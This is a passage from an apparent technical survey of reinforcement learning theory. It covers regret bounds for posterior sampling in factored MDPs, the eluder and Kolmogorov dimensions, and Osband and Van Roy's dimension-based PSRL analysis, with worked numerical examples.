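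Stronger assumptions can make planning tractable. *Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) assumes linear value functions, so it restricts the values as well as the transitions.

### Learning the graph

The agent may not know which variables influence each other. Rosenberg and Mansour gave the first regret bound for this case, assuming that the agent knows the possible values of each variable and a limit on scope size. Their optimistic algorithm, SLF-UCRL, relies on the fact that adding variables to a scope does not change the predictions if the scope already contains everything relevant. Suppose a candidate scope for machine 5 omits machine 6. If machine 5 breaks down 10% of the time when machine 6 is running and 40% of the time when it is blocked, the candidate is wrong, and the algorithm discards it once the observed difference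 is too large to be chance. The algorithm can keep a wrong scope only if that scope's predictions stay close to those of the true one.

With ten machines, one action variable and scopes of size four, each machine has 330 candidate scopes, and there are about 10²⁵ possible graphs. SLF-UCRL avoids enumerating the graphs by letting the imaginary policy choose scopes along with actions. But its regret bound is larger than DORL's bound for a known graph by a factor of the number of candidate scopes times √J, here 330 × 16 = 5,280. Rosenberg and Mansour expect that better methods can remove the √J and leave open whether the factor of the number of candidate scopes is necessary. In a simulated ring of four servers, where a failure makes neighbouring servers more likely to fail, SLF-UCRL had about the same regret as UCRL-Factored, which was given the graph.

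A Bayesian agent can instead treat the graph as another unknown. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes an agent that keeps a collection of sampled graphs, each with a weight and its own Dirichlet distributions, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each transition. If two graphs start with equal weight and assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 to a breakdown, their weights after a breakdown are 0.8 and 0.2.

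Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with PSRL. Their algorithm, C-PSRL, starts from a partial graph, such as the causal links that doctors already know between a patient's symptoms and treatments. Before each episode it draws a complete graph that contains these links, then draws transition probabilities for that graph, and plans as usual. They prove a Bayesian regret of

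Õ( (H^(5/2) · N^(1+Z/2) · m + √(H · 2^(d−η))) · √K ),

where Z is the largest allowed scope, d is the number of state and action variables, and η is the number of links into each variable that the agent is sure to know in advance. The first term is the cost of learning the probabilities and the second is the cost of learning the graph. Each additional known link per variable divides the second term by √2.

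For the ten-machine line with no known links, the first term is about 1.1 million times √K and the second about 200 times √K. The first term is 40 times the corresponding bound for PSRL with a known graph, so most of the increase comes from a looser analysis of the probabilities. The exponential in the second term is a simplification, since the proof needs only the number of candidate scopes for one variable. With 40 variables and scopes of at most four, that number is about 100,000, while 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.

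In experiments on random factored MDPs with two known links per variable, C-PSRL had much less regret than PSRL without a graph, and its regret was close to that of PSRL with the full graph. In a taxi simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, C-PSRL found a good policy, while the regret of ordinary PSRL was still growing linearly after 400 episodes. Mutti and colleagues also show that if omitting any true link would noticeably reduce the optimal value, a graph picked at random from a long enough run contains all the true links with high probability, though it may also contain false ones.

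### Graphs with repeated parts

The factored MDPs above use the same graph at every step. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning on Graphs* (Robert, Faisal and Pike-Burke, 2025) allows the connections to change during an episode. It arranges the environment in layers of nodes, and the agent moves through one layer per step. Each node has its own state and action, and its state depends on its parents in the previous layer. In a wind farm, for instance, each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, and turning a turbine slightly can steer its wake away from them.

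Their algorithm, PSGRL, pools data from similar nodes. It assumes that nodes with the same number of parents and the same available actions at those parents follow the same transition rule. For a class of n such nodes with d parents each, the regret from learning transitions is

Õ( H · √((XY)^d · n · X · K) ),

where X is the number of states and Y the largest number of actions per node. Nine similar nodes provide nine observations per episode of the same rule, so they triple this term. If the agent learned nine separate rules, the term would be nine times as large. The graph helps only if it is sparse. A node that depends on the entire previous layer has as many contexts as that layer has joint state-action pairs.

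In a network-flow problem, PSGRL and PSRL did equally well on a simple chain, where the graph adds no information, but PSGRL's advantage grew on larger diamond-shaped networks. PSGRL also had less regret than PSRL in simulated wind farms with six and nine turbines. Like Osband and Van Roy, Robert and colleagues assume that the agent knows the graph. Planning still takes time proportional to the square of the largest number of joint states in a layer.

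The wind-farm experiments used wind speeds rounded to the nearest 0.1 metres per second between 6 and 10, which gives 41 values. Rounding to 0.01 would give 401 values and make the transition bound for turbines with two parents about 31 times as large, although the physics would be the same. With exact wind speeds, there would be infinitely many contexts and the bound would be useless.

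## Eluder dimension and Kolmogorov dimension

Counting contexts does not work for continuous inputs, so theorists use two other measures of size. The *Kolmogorov dimension* describes how many different functions a learner must distinguish using the data. The *eluder dimension* describes how long a learner can keep encountering inputs whose outputs are still uncertain given its earlier data. Russo and Van Roy (2013) used both measures in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* to bound the regret of Thompson sampling in bandit problems, and Osband and Van Roy did the same for PSRL in 2014.

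Two measures are needed because a learner can make errors for two reasons. When there are many candidate functions, a wrong one may fit noisy data better than the true one by chance. And even a learner that knows the outputs at all its past inputs may know nothing about the output at the next one.

### Covering numbers

Suppose that the true function is one of finitely many candidates. After some noisy observations, the learner keeps every candidate whose predictions are close to those of the best-fitting one. Russo and Van Roy work out how close is close enough. Take one wrong candidate, and add up its squared differences from the true function over all past inputs. Except with probability δ, the wrong candidate can fit the data better only if this total is at most 8σ² log(1/δ), where σ measures the noise. To cover a whole class F of candidates at once, the allowance has to grow to

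8σ² log(|F|/δ).

For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. With σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 19.8 for a thousand candidates and 33.6 for a million, so making the class a thousand times as large less than doubles the allowance.

When the function class F is infinite, a covering number replaces |F|. An α-cover of F is a finite set of functions such that every function in F is within α of one of them at every input. The covering number N(F, α) is the size of the smallest α-cover.

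Take a plant that mixes up to one litre of product from three ingredients. The value of a batch is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, where the x's are the amounts in litres and the θ's are unknown coefficients between 0 and 1. For α = 0.01, it is enough to consider 50 values of each coefficient, spaced 0.02 apart, which makes 50³ = 125,000 functions. For α = 0.001 there are 500³, or 125 million. Each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the number by 10³, and the exponent 3 is the Kolmogorov dimension. In general, it is

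dim_K(F) = lim sup log N(F, α) / log(1/α) as α shrinks to zero.

The Kolmogorov dimension of a function class with d coefficients is usually d. Finite classes have dimension zero, so their regret bounds use log |F| instead. The class of all functions on an interval with slopes between −1 and 1 has infinite dimension, because log N grows like 1/α, where N is the number of functions needed to cover the class to accuracy α.

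### Inputs that earlier inputs do not settle

The eluder dimension rests on a notion of dependence between inputs. According to Russo and Van Roy, an input x is *ε-dependent* on x₁, …, xₙ if every pair of functions f and f̃ in F with

√( Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̃(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfies |f(x) − f̃(x)| ≤ ε. In other words, two functions that nearly agree on the earlier inputs must nearly agree at x. If some pair violates this, x is *ε-independent* of the earlier inputs. The eluder dimension dim_E(F, ε) is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it. Allowing larger values ε′ ensures that the dimension never falls when ε shrinks.

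The eluder dimension is named after an imaginary opponent, the eluder, who tries to keep choosing inputs that the learner understands poorly. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) gives the standard example of a politician who answers question after question without revealing a position.

In an MDP, the input is a state-action pair and the output may be a vector, such as the average next position and velocity. Osband and Van Roy therefore replace the absolute differences with Euclidean distances between output vectors. Their definition also covers discrete states, which they write as vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

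### Finite, linear and generalised linear classes

No input can appear twice in the sequence, because once x is there, any two functions whose total difference on the earlier inputs is at most ε also differ by at most ε at x. On a finite domain, the dimension is therefore at most the number of points, which is SA for a table of state-action pairs. The dimension equals SA when the table's entries are unrelated. Noise may force the learner to visit each pair many times, but the allowance for noise, rather than the eluder dimension, accounts for those repeats.

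In the mixing example, three exact observations suffice, because a litre of each pure ingredient reveals the three coefficients and hence the value of every mixture. When ε is positive, the sequence can be longer, because functions that approximately agree on the earlier inputs can still differ by more than ε on a new one. With one ingredient, for example, f(x) = θx, and two functions whose coefficients differ by D differ by Dx at input x. They count as agreeing on the earlier inputs as long as D is at most ε/√(x₁² + … + xₙ²). A new input is therefore independent only if its square exceeds the sum of all the earlier squares, which means that adding it more than doubles the sum.

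For ε = 0.01, the first input must be above 0.01 and none can exceed 1, so the longest possible sequence has 15 inputs. For ε = 0.001, it has 21. With three ingredients, we can build such a sequence for each one, so the dimension at ε = 0.01 is at least 45. The general bound by Osband and Van Roy gives about 183.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a matching lower bound of order d · log(R/ε) for linear functions of d variables whose coefficient vectors have length at most R, so the dependence on log(1/ε) is unavoidable.

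Osband and Van Roy bound the dimension of four standard classes. In the table, φ(x) is a list of p known features of the input, θ contains the unknown coefficients, and n is the number of outputs.

| Class | Form | Eluder dimension, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Finite domain | Any function on X points | X |
| Linear | θφ(x) | np |
| Quadratic | φ(x)ᵀθφ(x), one output | p² |
| Generalised linear | g(θφ(x)), with g increasing | r²np |

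For the vehicle with six state variables and two controls, np is 6 × 8 = 48, which equals the number of coefficients. This may be too high. Each input reveals six outputs, so without noise, eight linearly independent inputs would determine all 48 coefficients.

In the last row, r is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest slope of g. Where g is nearly flat, large differences in the coefficients barely change the output, but the same differences can change it a lot where g is steep. This raises the eluder dimension. The logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, has slope 0.25 at zero and about 0.0066 at ±5, so between −5 and 5, r is about 38 and r² about 1,400. The Kolmogorov dimension stays at the number of coefficients, because a flat g only brings the functions closer together.

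### One good input among a thousand

The two dimensions can be far apart. Consider 1,000 inputs and 1,001 functions. One function is zero everywhere, and each of the others is 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere. The log of the class size is about 6.9. But the eluder can present all 1,000 inputs in any order. At each new input, the zero function and the function with its 1 there agree on everything so far and still differ by 1. For every ε below 1, the eluder dimension is exactly 1,000. (Russo and Van Roy give the example without the zero function. The last input then follows by elimination, so the dimension is one less than the number of inputs they state.)

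A learner looking for the 1 faces the same difficulty. If all positions are equally likely, it needs about 500 attempts on average, and no strategy for choosing inputs can lower that average. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a similar class to show that regret cannot depend on log |F| alone. Each of their functions gives a reward of 1 for one action and 1/2 for all others. With a million actions and 10,000 steps, a bound of √(T log |F|) would be about 370. But a learner has a 1% chance of finding the good action in that time, so its expected regret is nearly 5,000.

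Prediction from random examples is much easier. A learner that always predicts 0 is wrong on one input in a thousand before it has seen any data. Theorists measure the difficulty of such prediction by the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Here it is 1, because no function is 1 at two inputs. Russo and Van Roy explain the contrast by how informative an observation has to be. The possibility of observing a 1, which would determine the function's value at every other input, is enough to keep the VC dimension low. The eluder dimension is low only if the learner gains information whatever it observes, and a 0 reveals almost nothing about the other inputs.

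The eluder also chooses the order of the inputs, which can make a class look harder than it is. Suppose an engineer wants to find which of 1,000 loads is the lowest that breaks a type of beam. If the eluder raises the load one unit at a time, the next result stays uncertain for all 1,000 loads. An engineer with enough spare beams would start with the middle load and halve the remaining range with each test, finishing after ten tests.

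For two-valued functions, Li and colleagues show that a large eluder dimension can arise only from these two patterns. They call the length of the longest single-point pattern the *star number* and the length of the longest staircase, as in the beam tests, the *threshold dimension*. If m is the larger of the two, the eluder dimension is between m and 4^m. *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (2026) gives another description of the eluder dimension for two-valued classes. Up to an additive constant, it equals the length of the longest chain of partial functions from a suitable collection, where each function extends the one before.

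### A single neuron can be exponentially hard

Until 2021, nearly all the known classes with a small eluder dimension were generalised linear models or could be rewritten as such. Li and colleagues then found a very different one. In an equivalent example, a lamp is connected to some of d switches, and flipping any connected switch turns the lamp on if it was off, or off if it was on. Testing each switch separately reveals the wiring, and the eluder dimension is at most d. With 20 switches there are about a million possible wirings, and writing them all as a generalised linear model with an increasing g would take at least 1,023 features.

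Neural networks are a much less favourable case. Their most common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes

f(x) = max{0, ⟨θ, x⟩ + b},

where ⟨θ, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the inputs. It has d + 1 parameters for d inputs, so its Kolmogorov dimension is at most d + 1. The bound for generalised linear models does not apply, because the function is flat wherever the sum is negative and r is infinite.

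Li and colleagues prove that a single ReLU has an eluder dimension of at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits the size of the parameters. They hide the single-point class inside it:

1. They choose many points on the surface of the unit sphere, far enough apart that ⟨u, v⟩ ≤ 1 − ε for any two of them.
2. For each point u they take the function max{0, ⟨u, x⟩ − (1 − ε)}. It equals ε at u, since ⟨u, u⟩ = 1, and zero at all the other points.
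3. They compare each of these functions with the zero function. As in the earlier example, observations at the other points never reveal whether there is a bump at u.

A high-dimensional sphere has room for an enormous number of such bumps. With d = 20, R = 2 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, for a function with 21 parameters. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently proved a lower bound of order ε^−(d−1) in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*.

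The effect on regret bounds is severe. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that proofs often set ε = 1/T. The dimension is then at least of order T^(d−1), so a regret bound of √(d_E · T) is no longer sublinear. A larger ε helps a little. Foster and Rakhlin's bandit bound allows any ε but adds a term εT. With 20 inputs (d = 20), the best choice of ε still gives a bound of at least order T^(20/21). Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step would fall to 0.1 only after 10²¹ steps.

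### Whether the measure or the problem is to blame

For a single ReLU, the large eluder dimension reflects a real difficulty. Dong and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of ε^−(d−2) samples in the worst case to find a nearly optimal action. The reward can be positive only on a tiny cap of the sphere, and observing zero reward elsewhere does not reveal where the cap is. Replacing the ReLU with a strictly increasing function with bounded derivatives makes the problem tractable, because every observation then gives information about which direction increases the reward. The same change does not keep the eluder dimension small in larger networks, because two layers of "leaky" ReLUs, which have a small positive slope in place of the flat part, can reproduce an ordinary ReLU, so the same lower bound applies.

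Dong and colleagues also describe an easy environment in which optimism fails. The true reward is linear, but the learner allows for any two-layer network of a certain width. An optimistic agent keeps trying places where the reward might have an unseen bump, and each attempt rules out only an exponentially small share of the possible bumps. The theorem is about optimistic agents, but a Thompson sampler would look for bumps only as often as they appeared in its posterior samples, so its behavior would depend heavily on the prior.

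Dong and colleagues' algorithm, ViOlin, aims for a local optimum rather than the global one. It learns a model that predicts the reward and its slope and curvature, and moves to the action with the highest predicted reward. For two-layer networks, its regret relative to a local optimum is of order T^(3/4) and does not depend on the number of action variables. This result requires noise-free rewards. They show that with noisy rewards, even finding a local optimum can take a number of samples proportional to the dimension.

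### Alternatives to the eluder dimension

In other problems, the eluder dimension is large only because optimistic agents and Thompson samplers explore badly. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 slot machines pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. There are also ten buttons, and each pays 0.1 or nothing depending on a different binary digit of the good machine's number. Pressing all ten reveals the machine. An optimistic agent never presses a button, because some machine might pay 1. A Thompson sampler never presses one either, because a button is not the best action in any model it can draw. Both try about 500 machines on average to find the good one. The eluder dimension is at least 999 with or without the buttons, because the eluder can choose only machines.

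The *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Foster and Rakhlin present as the better measure, takes such actions into account. Given the current estimate f̂ and a weight γ, it is

min over p, max over f in F, of E[ max f − f(a) − γ · (f(a) − f̂(a))² ],

where the agent draws its action a from the distribution p, and max f is the highest reward under f. The difference max f − f(a) is the regret if f is true. The squared term is large when the action would expose an error in the estimate. A good p keeps the regret low under every f, except where the agent would quickly discover its mistake. Foster and Rakhlin state that the coefficient determines the best achievable regret for bandits up to a factor for estimation, which is of order log |F|. Attaining it requires an algorithm built around this trade-off, so the coefficient does not directly bound the regret of PSRL.

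Other measures stay closer to the eluder dimension but add up the size of each surprise instead of counting those above ε. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, use the smallest number d that satisfies

Σₜ (fₜ(xₜ) − gₜ(xₜ))² / (ε + Σ_{s<t} (fₜ(xₛ) − gₜ(xₛ))²) ≤ d

for every sequence of T inputs and every choice of function pairs fₜ and gₜ. Each term compares a disagreement at the new input with the disagreement the learner could already have noticed. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) shows that a related sum, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, is at most the eluder dimension up to logarithmic factors.

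Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh study a variant of Thompson sampling that aims to favour good actions while keeping some variety. Their bounds still contain both the Kolmogorov dimension, which reflects the number of candidates, and the eluder dimension, which reflects the difficulty of exploration. In a sparse linear model where only 10 of 1,000 coefficients are nonzero, the Kolmogorov dimension is of order 10 × log 1,000 ≈ 69. The general bound on the eluder dimension remains of order 1,000, because the learner does not know which ten coefficients matter.

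A further remedy is to ignore functions that are far from the true one. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, consider logistic models of rare events, such as clicks on advertisements, where the probability can be as low as e^(−S) for coefficient vectors of length S. They look for bounds that shrink when the best action has a very low expected cost, but prove that the ordinary eluder dimension of the associated losses can grow exponentially with S, which cancels the gain. Their lower bound on this dimension is small unless S is large, because the exponent is only S/4,300 when there are more than S inputs. The ordinary definition allows any threshold ε′ ≥ ε, but their *localised* eluder dimension allows only thresholds up to a limit σ, which excludes functions whose total excess loss at the earlier inputs exceeds σ. If σ is small enough, the localised dimension grows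 like d · log(1/ε), and the factor e^S appears instead in a part of the regret bound that, apart from the allowance for noise, grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps.

All these measures describe a class of functions without reference to an MDP. For agents that learn value functions, theorists often use the *Bellman-eluder dimension*, which applies the idea of eluder dimension to Bellman errors and therefore depends on the environment's transitions as well as on the class. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives its value as SA for tabular MDPs, the same as the ordinary eluder dimension of a table.

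## The regret bound in terms of dimension

An agent in an unknown MDP must learn the mean reward and the average next state as functions of the current state and action. In their 2014 paper on the eluder dimension, Osband and Van Roy bounded the Bayesian regret of PSRL in terms of the Kolmogorov and eluder dimensions of the classes that contain these functions. The number of states does not appear in the bound, so the bound can be finite when states are continuous.

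Earlier guarantees for continuous problems were much weaker. According to Osband and Van Roy, the most general one assumed only that rewards and transitions vary smoothly over a d-dimensional space. It gave a regret bound of order T^((2d+α)/(2d+2α)), where α measures the smoothness and is at most 1. With d = 5 and α = 1, the exponent is 11/12. Reducing the average loss per step tenfold would then take 10¹² times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many under a bound of order √T. Bounds of order √T existed for linear systems, but their constants grew exponentially with the dimension unless the system was sparse.

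### The theorem and its assumptions

Let ℛ be the class of possible mean-reward functions and 𝒫 the class of possible functions for the average next state. The expected regret of PSRL is

Õ( σ_R · √(d_K(ℛ) · d_E(ℛ) · T) + E[L] · σ_P · √(d_K(𝒫) · d_E(𝒫) · T) ).

Here d_K is the Kolmogorov dimension, d_E is the eluder dimension at precision ε = 1/T, and σ_R and σ_P measure the noise in rewards and transitions. L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how much future reward can be lost to an error in the predicted next state, and E[L] is its average under the prior.

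If episodes last only one step, the agent has no transitions to learn and only the reward term remains. When the reward is linear in d unknown coefficients, both dimensions are of order d, so this term is of order √(d · d · T) = d√T. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* gives the same rate for linear bandits. This rate is the best possible, since *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (2020) cites a lower bound of order d√T for such problems.

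The formula above is a corollary of a theorem with explicit constants. For each of the two classes, the theorem defines

D = 1 + H·C·d_E + 8·√(d_E · (4C + √(2σ² log(32T³)))) + 8σ·√(2 · n · d_E · T),

where C limits the size of the function's output and n is log(8T · N), with N the covering number at accuracy 1/T². The regret is at most D for the rewards, plus E[L] · T/(T − 1) times D for the transitions, plus a constant. Only the last term of D grows like √T. The Kolmogorov dimension enters through n, which is about 2·d_K·log T when d_K is large. Without noise, the last term disappears, and for linear functions the rest grows only logarithmically with T.

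The theorem assumes that states are vectors and that the next state is its average plus noise, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It also assumes that the true MDP is drawn from the prior and that the functions the prior allows are bounded. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* that boundedness rules out Gaussian process priors. It also rules out an ordinary normal prior on the coefficients of a linear model, because that prior allows arbitrarily large coefficients.

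### The Lipschitz condition on future value

Let U_h(Φ) be the expected reward from step h + 1 onwards under the best policy, when the next state has distribution Φ. The theorem requires that

|U_h(Φ) − U_h(Φ′)| ≤ L · ‖mean of Φ − mean of Φ′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Suppose L is 4 units of reward per metre and the sampled MDP misplaces a robot's average next position by 0.05 metres. The resulting error in future value is then at most 0.2. The choice of units makes no difference to the regret bound, because measuring in centimetres multiplies σ_P by 100 and divides L by 100.

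The condition applies to the expected value of the next state, so the value function itself may have jumps. Suppose the robot earns 1 if it ends up past a line and 0 otherwise. The value jumps at the line, and if the robot moved without noise, no finite L would work. But if its next position has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, moving the average position by a centimetre changes the chance of crossing by at most about 4 percentage points, so L ≈ 4 per metre.

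The right-hand side contains only the means, so two distributions with the same mean must have the same future value. This always holds if the noise has the same distribution everywhere. It fails if the robot can take either a steady or an erratic step to the same average position just short of the line. The erratic step is more likely to cross the line even though the means are equal, so no finite L satisfies the condition.

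### Least-squares confidence sets

As in the tabular proof, expected regret equals the expected sum of the sampled MDP's one-step errors along the agent's path. The tabular proof bounds these errors by counting visits to each state-action pair. With continuous states, the agent may never visit the same pair twice, so the dimension-based proof needs confidence sets for whole functions.

Each set contains the functions whose predictions are close to those of the least-squares fit f̂, the function in the class with the smallest total squared error so far:

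Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ)‖² ≤ β.

The required size of β depends on how easily a wrong function can fit the data better than the true one. Let Q be the sum of squared differences between the two functions on the past inputs. On average, the wrong function's total squared error is larger by Q. Noise changes this difference with a standard deviation of about 2σ√Q, so the wrong function fits better only if the difference falls at least √Q/(2σ) standard deviations below its mean. For normal noise, the probability of this is at most e^(−Q/(8σ²)). With σ = 1/2 and Q = 20, this bound is about 1 in 22,000. Setting the bound equal to δ gives Q = 8σ² log(1/δ), which explains the allowance for a single wrong function in the previous section.

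For the whole class, log(N/δ) again replaces log(1/δ), and the proof adds a small correction for functions that lie between members of the cover. With a cover of accuracy 1/T², the correction is negligible for large T, and β is about 16σ²·d_K·log T when d_K is large.

The true functions lie in their sets with high probability, and the posterior sampling identity implies that the sampled functions do too. With δ = 1/(8T), episodes in which any of these functions falls outside its set add only a constant to the expected regret.

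### Counting uncertain predictions

The *width* of a confidence set at an input x is the largest distance between the predictions of any two of its functions at x. The central lemma states that, over T steps, the width at the agent's current input exceeds ε at most

(4β/ε² + H) · d_E

times, where d_E is the eluder dimension at precision ε. The argument for an agent that updates after every step is as follows.

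1. If the width at x exceeds ε, two functions in the set differ by more than ε at x. Both are within √β of the least-squares fit on the past inputs, so they are within 2√β of each other. Their squared differences on the past inputs therefore add up to at most 4β.
2. If x is ε-dependent on a group of past inputs, the squared differences within that group must add up to more than ε². Otherwise the two functions would have to nearly agree at x as well. So x can depend on fewer than 4β/ε² separate groups.
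3. Now place the inputs with widths above ε into G groups, adding each input to a group of which it is independent. By the definition of the eluder dimension, no group can grow beyond d_E members. After at most G · d_E inputs, the next one must depend on every group. By step 2, this is impossible if G is at least 4β/ε², so there can be at most about (4β/ε² + 1) · d_E such inputs.

PSRL updates its posterior only between episodes, so the confidence set does not yet reflect inputs from the current episode. Up to H − 1 of the groups may contain such inputs, so the 1 becomes H.

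The previous section's allowance was 33.6 for a class of a million functions with noise σ = 1/2. If d_E is 10 and H is 20, the width exceeds 0.2 at most about 34,000 times and 0.1 at most about 135,000 times, no matter how long the agent runs.

### From widths to regret

To add up the widths, the proof sorts them from largest to smallest. If the j-th largest is w, then at least j of them are that large, and the lemma gives

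w ≤ √(4β·d_E / (j − H·d_E)).

This formula does not bound the largest H·d_E widths, but their sum is at most of order H·C·d_E. The others add up to at most 4√(β·d_E·T), by the same kind of sum as in the tabular proof, with d_E in place of SA. Widths below 1/T add at most 1 in total.

An error in the reward function adds at most the width of the reward set to the regret, and an error in the transition function adds at most Lₖ times the width of the transition set, where Lₖ is the Lipschitz constant of the sampled MDP. By the posterior sampling identity, Lₖ has the same average as the true MDP's constant L, so E[L] appears in the bound.

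This last step needs stronger assumptions than the theorem states. The paper defines L using next-state distributions from a single MDP, but the proof compares one from the sampled MDP with one from the true MDP. The proof also averages Lₖ separately from the widths, although both depend on the sampled MDP. Suppose Lₖ is 2 in half of the episodes and 0 in the rest, and the agent enters poorly understood states only when Lₖ is 2. The average of Lₖ is 1, but each uncertain prediction can add twice its width to the regret. A similar dependence invalidated the proof for Lazy PSRL. Replacing E[L] with an upper bound on L that holds for every MDP under the prior, and for distributions from different MDPs, makes the argument valid.

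### Linear-quadratic control in five dimensions

In a *linear-quadratic system*, the average next state is a linear function of the state and action, and each step has a cost that is a quadratic function of both. Suppose there are n state variables and no more than about as many controls. The transition function then has on the order of n² unknown coefficients, since each of its n outputs depends on order n inputs. The quadratic cost also has order n² coefficients. Both dimensions are of order n² for both functions, up to logarithms, so each part of the bound contains

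√(n² · n² · T) = n²√T.

The Lipschitz constant comes from the optimal value function, which has the form V(s) = −sᵀQs for a matrix Q that planners can compute. If states stay within a distance C of the origin and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of Q, then

|V(s) − V(s′)| = |(s + s′)ᵀQ(s − s′)| ≤ 2Cλ₁ · ‖s − s′‖.

The resulting regret bound is Õ(σCλ₁n²√T). To keep states bounded, Osband and Van Roy take any state that would leave the ball of radius C and move it back to the edge. The average next state is then no longer exactly linear near the edge, and the corollary does not account for this. The argument that 2Cλ₁ still works for the bounded system is also informal.

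One could instead divide the state space into a grid and treat each cell as a state of a tabular MDP. With five state variables and 20 cells per axis, this gives 20⁵ = 3.2 million states. The table lists the factors that multiply √T for a single control with ten levels and 20-step episodes, omitting constants, logarithms and the factor σCλ₁.

| State variables | Cells per axis | States | Dimension bound, n² | Lower bound without structure, √(HSA) |
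|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3.2 million | 25 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 102 million | 25 | 143,000 |
| 6 | 20 | 64 million | 36 | 113,000 |

A finer grid makes the tabular problem harder without changing the physical system, whereas n² stays the same.

The omitted constants are large. With five state variables and one control, the transition function has 30 coefficients, but the paper's bound on its eluder dimension is about 5,800 at a million steps if all inputs and coefficient matrices have norm at most 1. If the agent also knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, the full bound with σ_P = 0.1 and L = 1 falls below the maximum possible regret after about nine million steps. On the coarser five-variable grid, the lower bound of √(HSAT) stays above the maximum until about 640 million steps. With L = 10, the dimension bound takes about 1.4 billion steps to fall below the maximum, so its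 advantage depends heavily on L.

### The general theorem on a tabular MDP

The theorem also covers tabular MDPs, with each state written as a one-hot vector. For example, state 2 of 4 is (0, 1, 0, 0). The average next state is then the vector of transition probabilities, such as (0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0).

The eluder dimension of the transition function is at most SA, as for any table, and its Kolmogorov dimension is of order S²A, the number of transition probabilities. For the Lipschitz constant, let V be the vector of next-state values. It has S entries between 0 and H, so its length is at most H√S, and a change in the transition probabilities changes the expected value by at most H√S times the length of the change. The transition part of the bound is therefore of order

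H√S · √(S²A · SA · T) = H·S²·A·√T.

In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved a bound of HS√(AT) directly, which is smaller than the general bound by a factor of S√A. This factor is about 8.5 for an MDP the size of RiverSwim and about 3,200 for one with 1,000 states and 10 actions. For MDPs with the same rules at every step, Goo and Hong use the known minimax rate of √(HSAT) as a benchmark. The general bound exceeds this rate by a factor of about 93 for RiverSwim with 20-step episodes.

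A factor of √(SA) comes from using one allowance β, of order S²A, for the whole table. The confidence set allows all of the error to fall on a single state-action pair, whereas the direct proof gives each pair its own allowance, of order S. The remaining √S comes from the covering argument, which allows a Euclidean error of about √(S/n) in a pair's transition probabilities after n visits. The typical error of the observed frequencies is much smaller, at most 1/√n for any number of next states.

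The theorem also requires more of the model than planning does. An agent can act well with an inaccurate transition function if the errors do not affect the expected value of the next state. The algorithm in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* therefore fits its model to next-state values instead of complete next states. When transition probabilities are linear in the unknown parameters, the algorithm's worst-case regret bound is proportional to the number of parameters and close to a lower bound. According to the paper, this suggests that fitting a model to predict observations well brings little or no benefit.

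### A system that doubles small differences

The horizon H does not appear in the √T terms of the bound, but L can depend on it strongly. Suppose an agent pushes an object at the first step and can do nothing afterwards. The object's distance from a balance point then doubles at every step, apart from some noise. At step H, the agent receives a reward equal to the object's final position, which may be any number.

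A difference of one unit at step 2 becomes 2^(H−2) units at step H. With H = 20, this is 262,144, so an error of one millionth in the predicted position at step 2 changes the expected reward by 0.26. L is therefore 2^(H−2), and each additional step doubles the transition part of the regret bound. Noise does not change this, because it averages to zero and the reward is linear in the position.

Averaging L over the prior does not help much, because a few unstable systems can dominate the average. If the growth factor per step is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, half of the possible systems do not magnify differences, but the average of L is about 13,800.

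Fan and Ming (2020) point out in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* that the bound for linear-quadratic systems has the same problem. The value function contains a term in M^(H−1), where M is the matrix that multiplies the state at each step, so λ₁ can grow exponentially with H.

Whether it does so depends on the controls. Suppose an agent at position s takes action a, its next position is 2s + a on average, and each step costs s² + a². If the agent could not act, λ₁ would be 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(H−1), or about 3.7 × 10¹¹ for H = 20. An agent that can act chooses a to be about −1.62s, which brings the next position to about 0.38s on average and keeps λ₁ below 4.24 for every horizon.

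Fan and Ming also criticise the 2014 corollary for using the slope of the value function itself, when the theorem needs only the slope of the value function after noise has smoothed it. With bounded rewards, this smoothing keeps the slope from growing exponentially, and they used it to prove a regret bound polynomial in H.

### Models, resets and planners

If the true MDP lies outside the model class, the theorem offers no guarantee. An agent that uses linear models for a vehicle with strong air resistance will never sample the true dynamics, however much data it collects, and its average loss per step may never approach zero.

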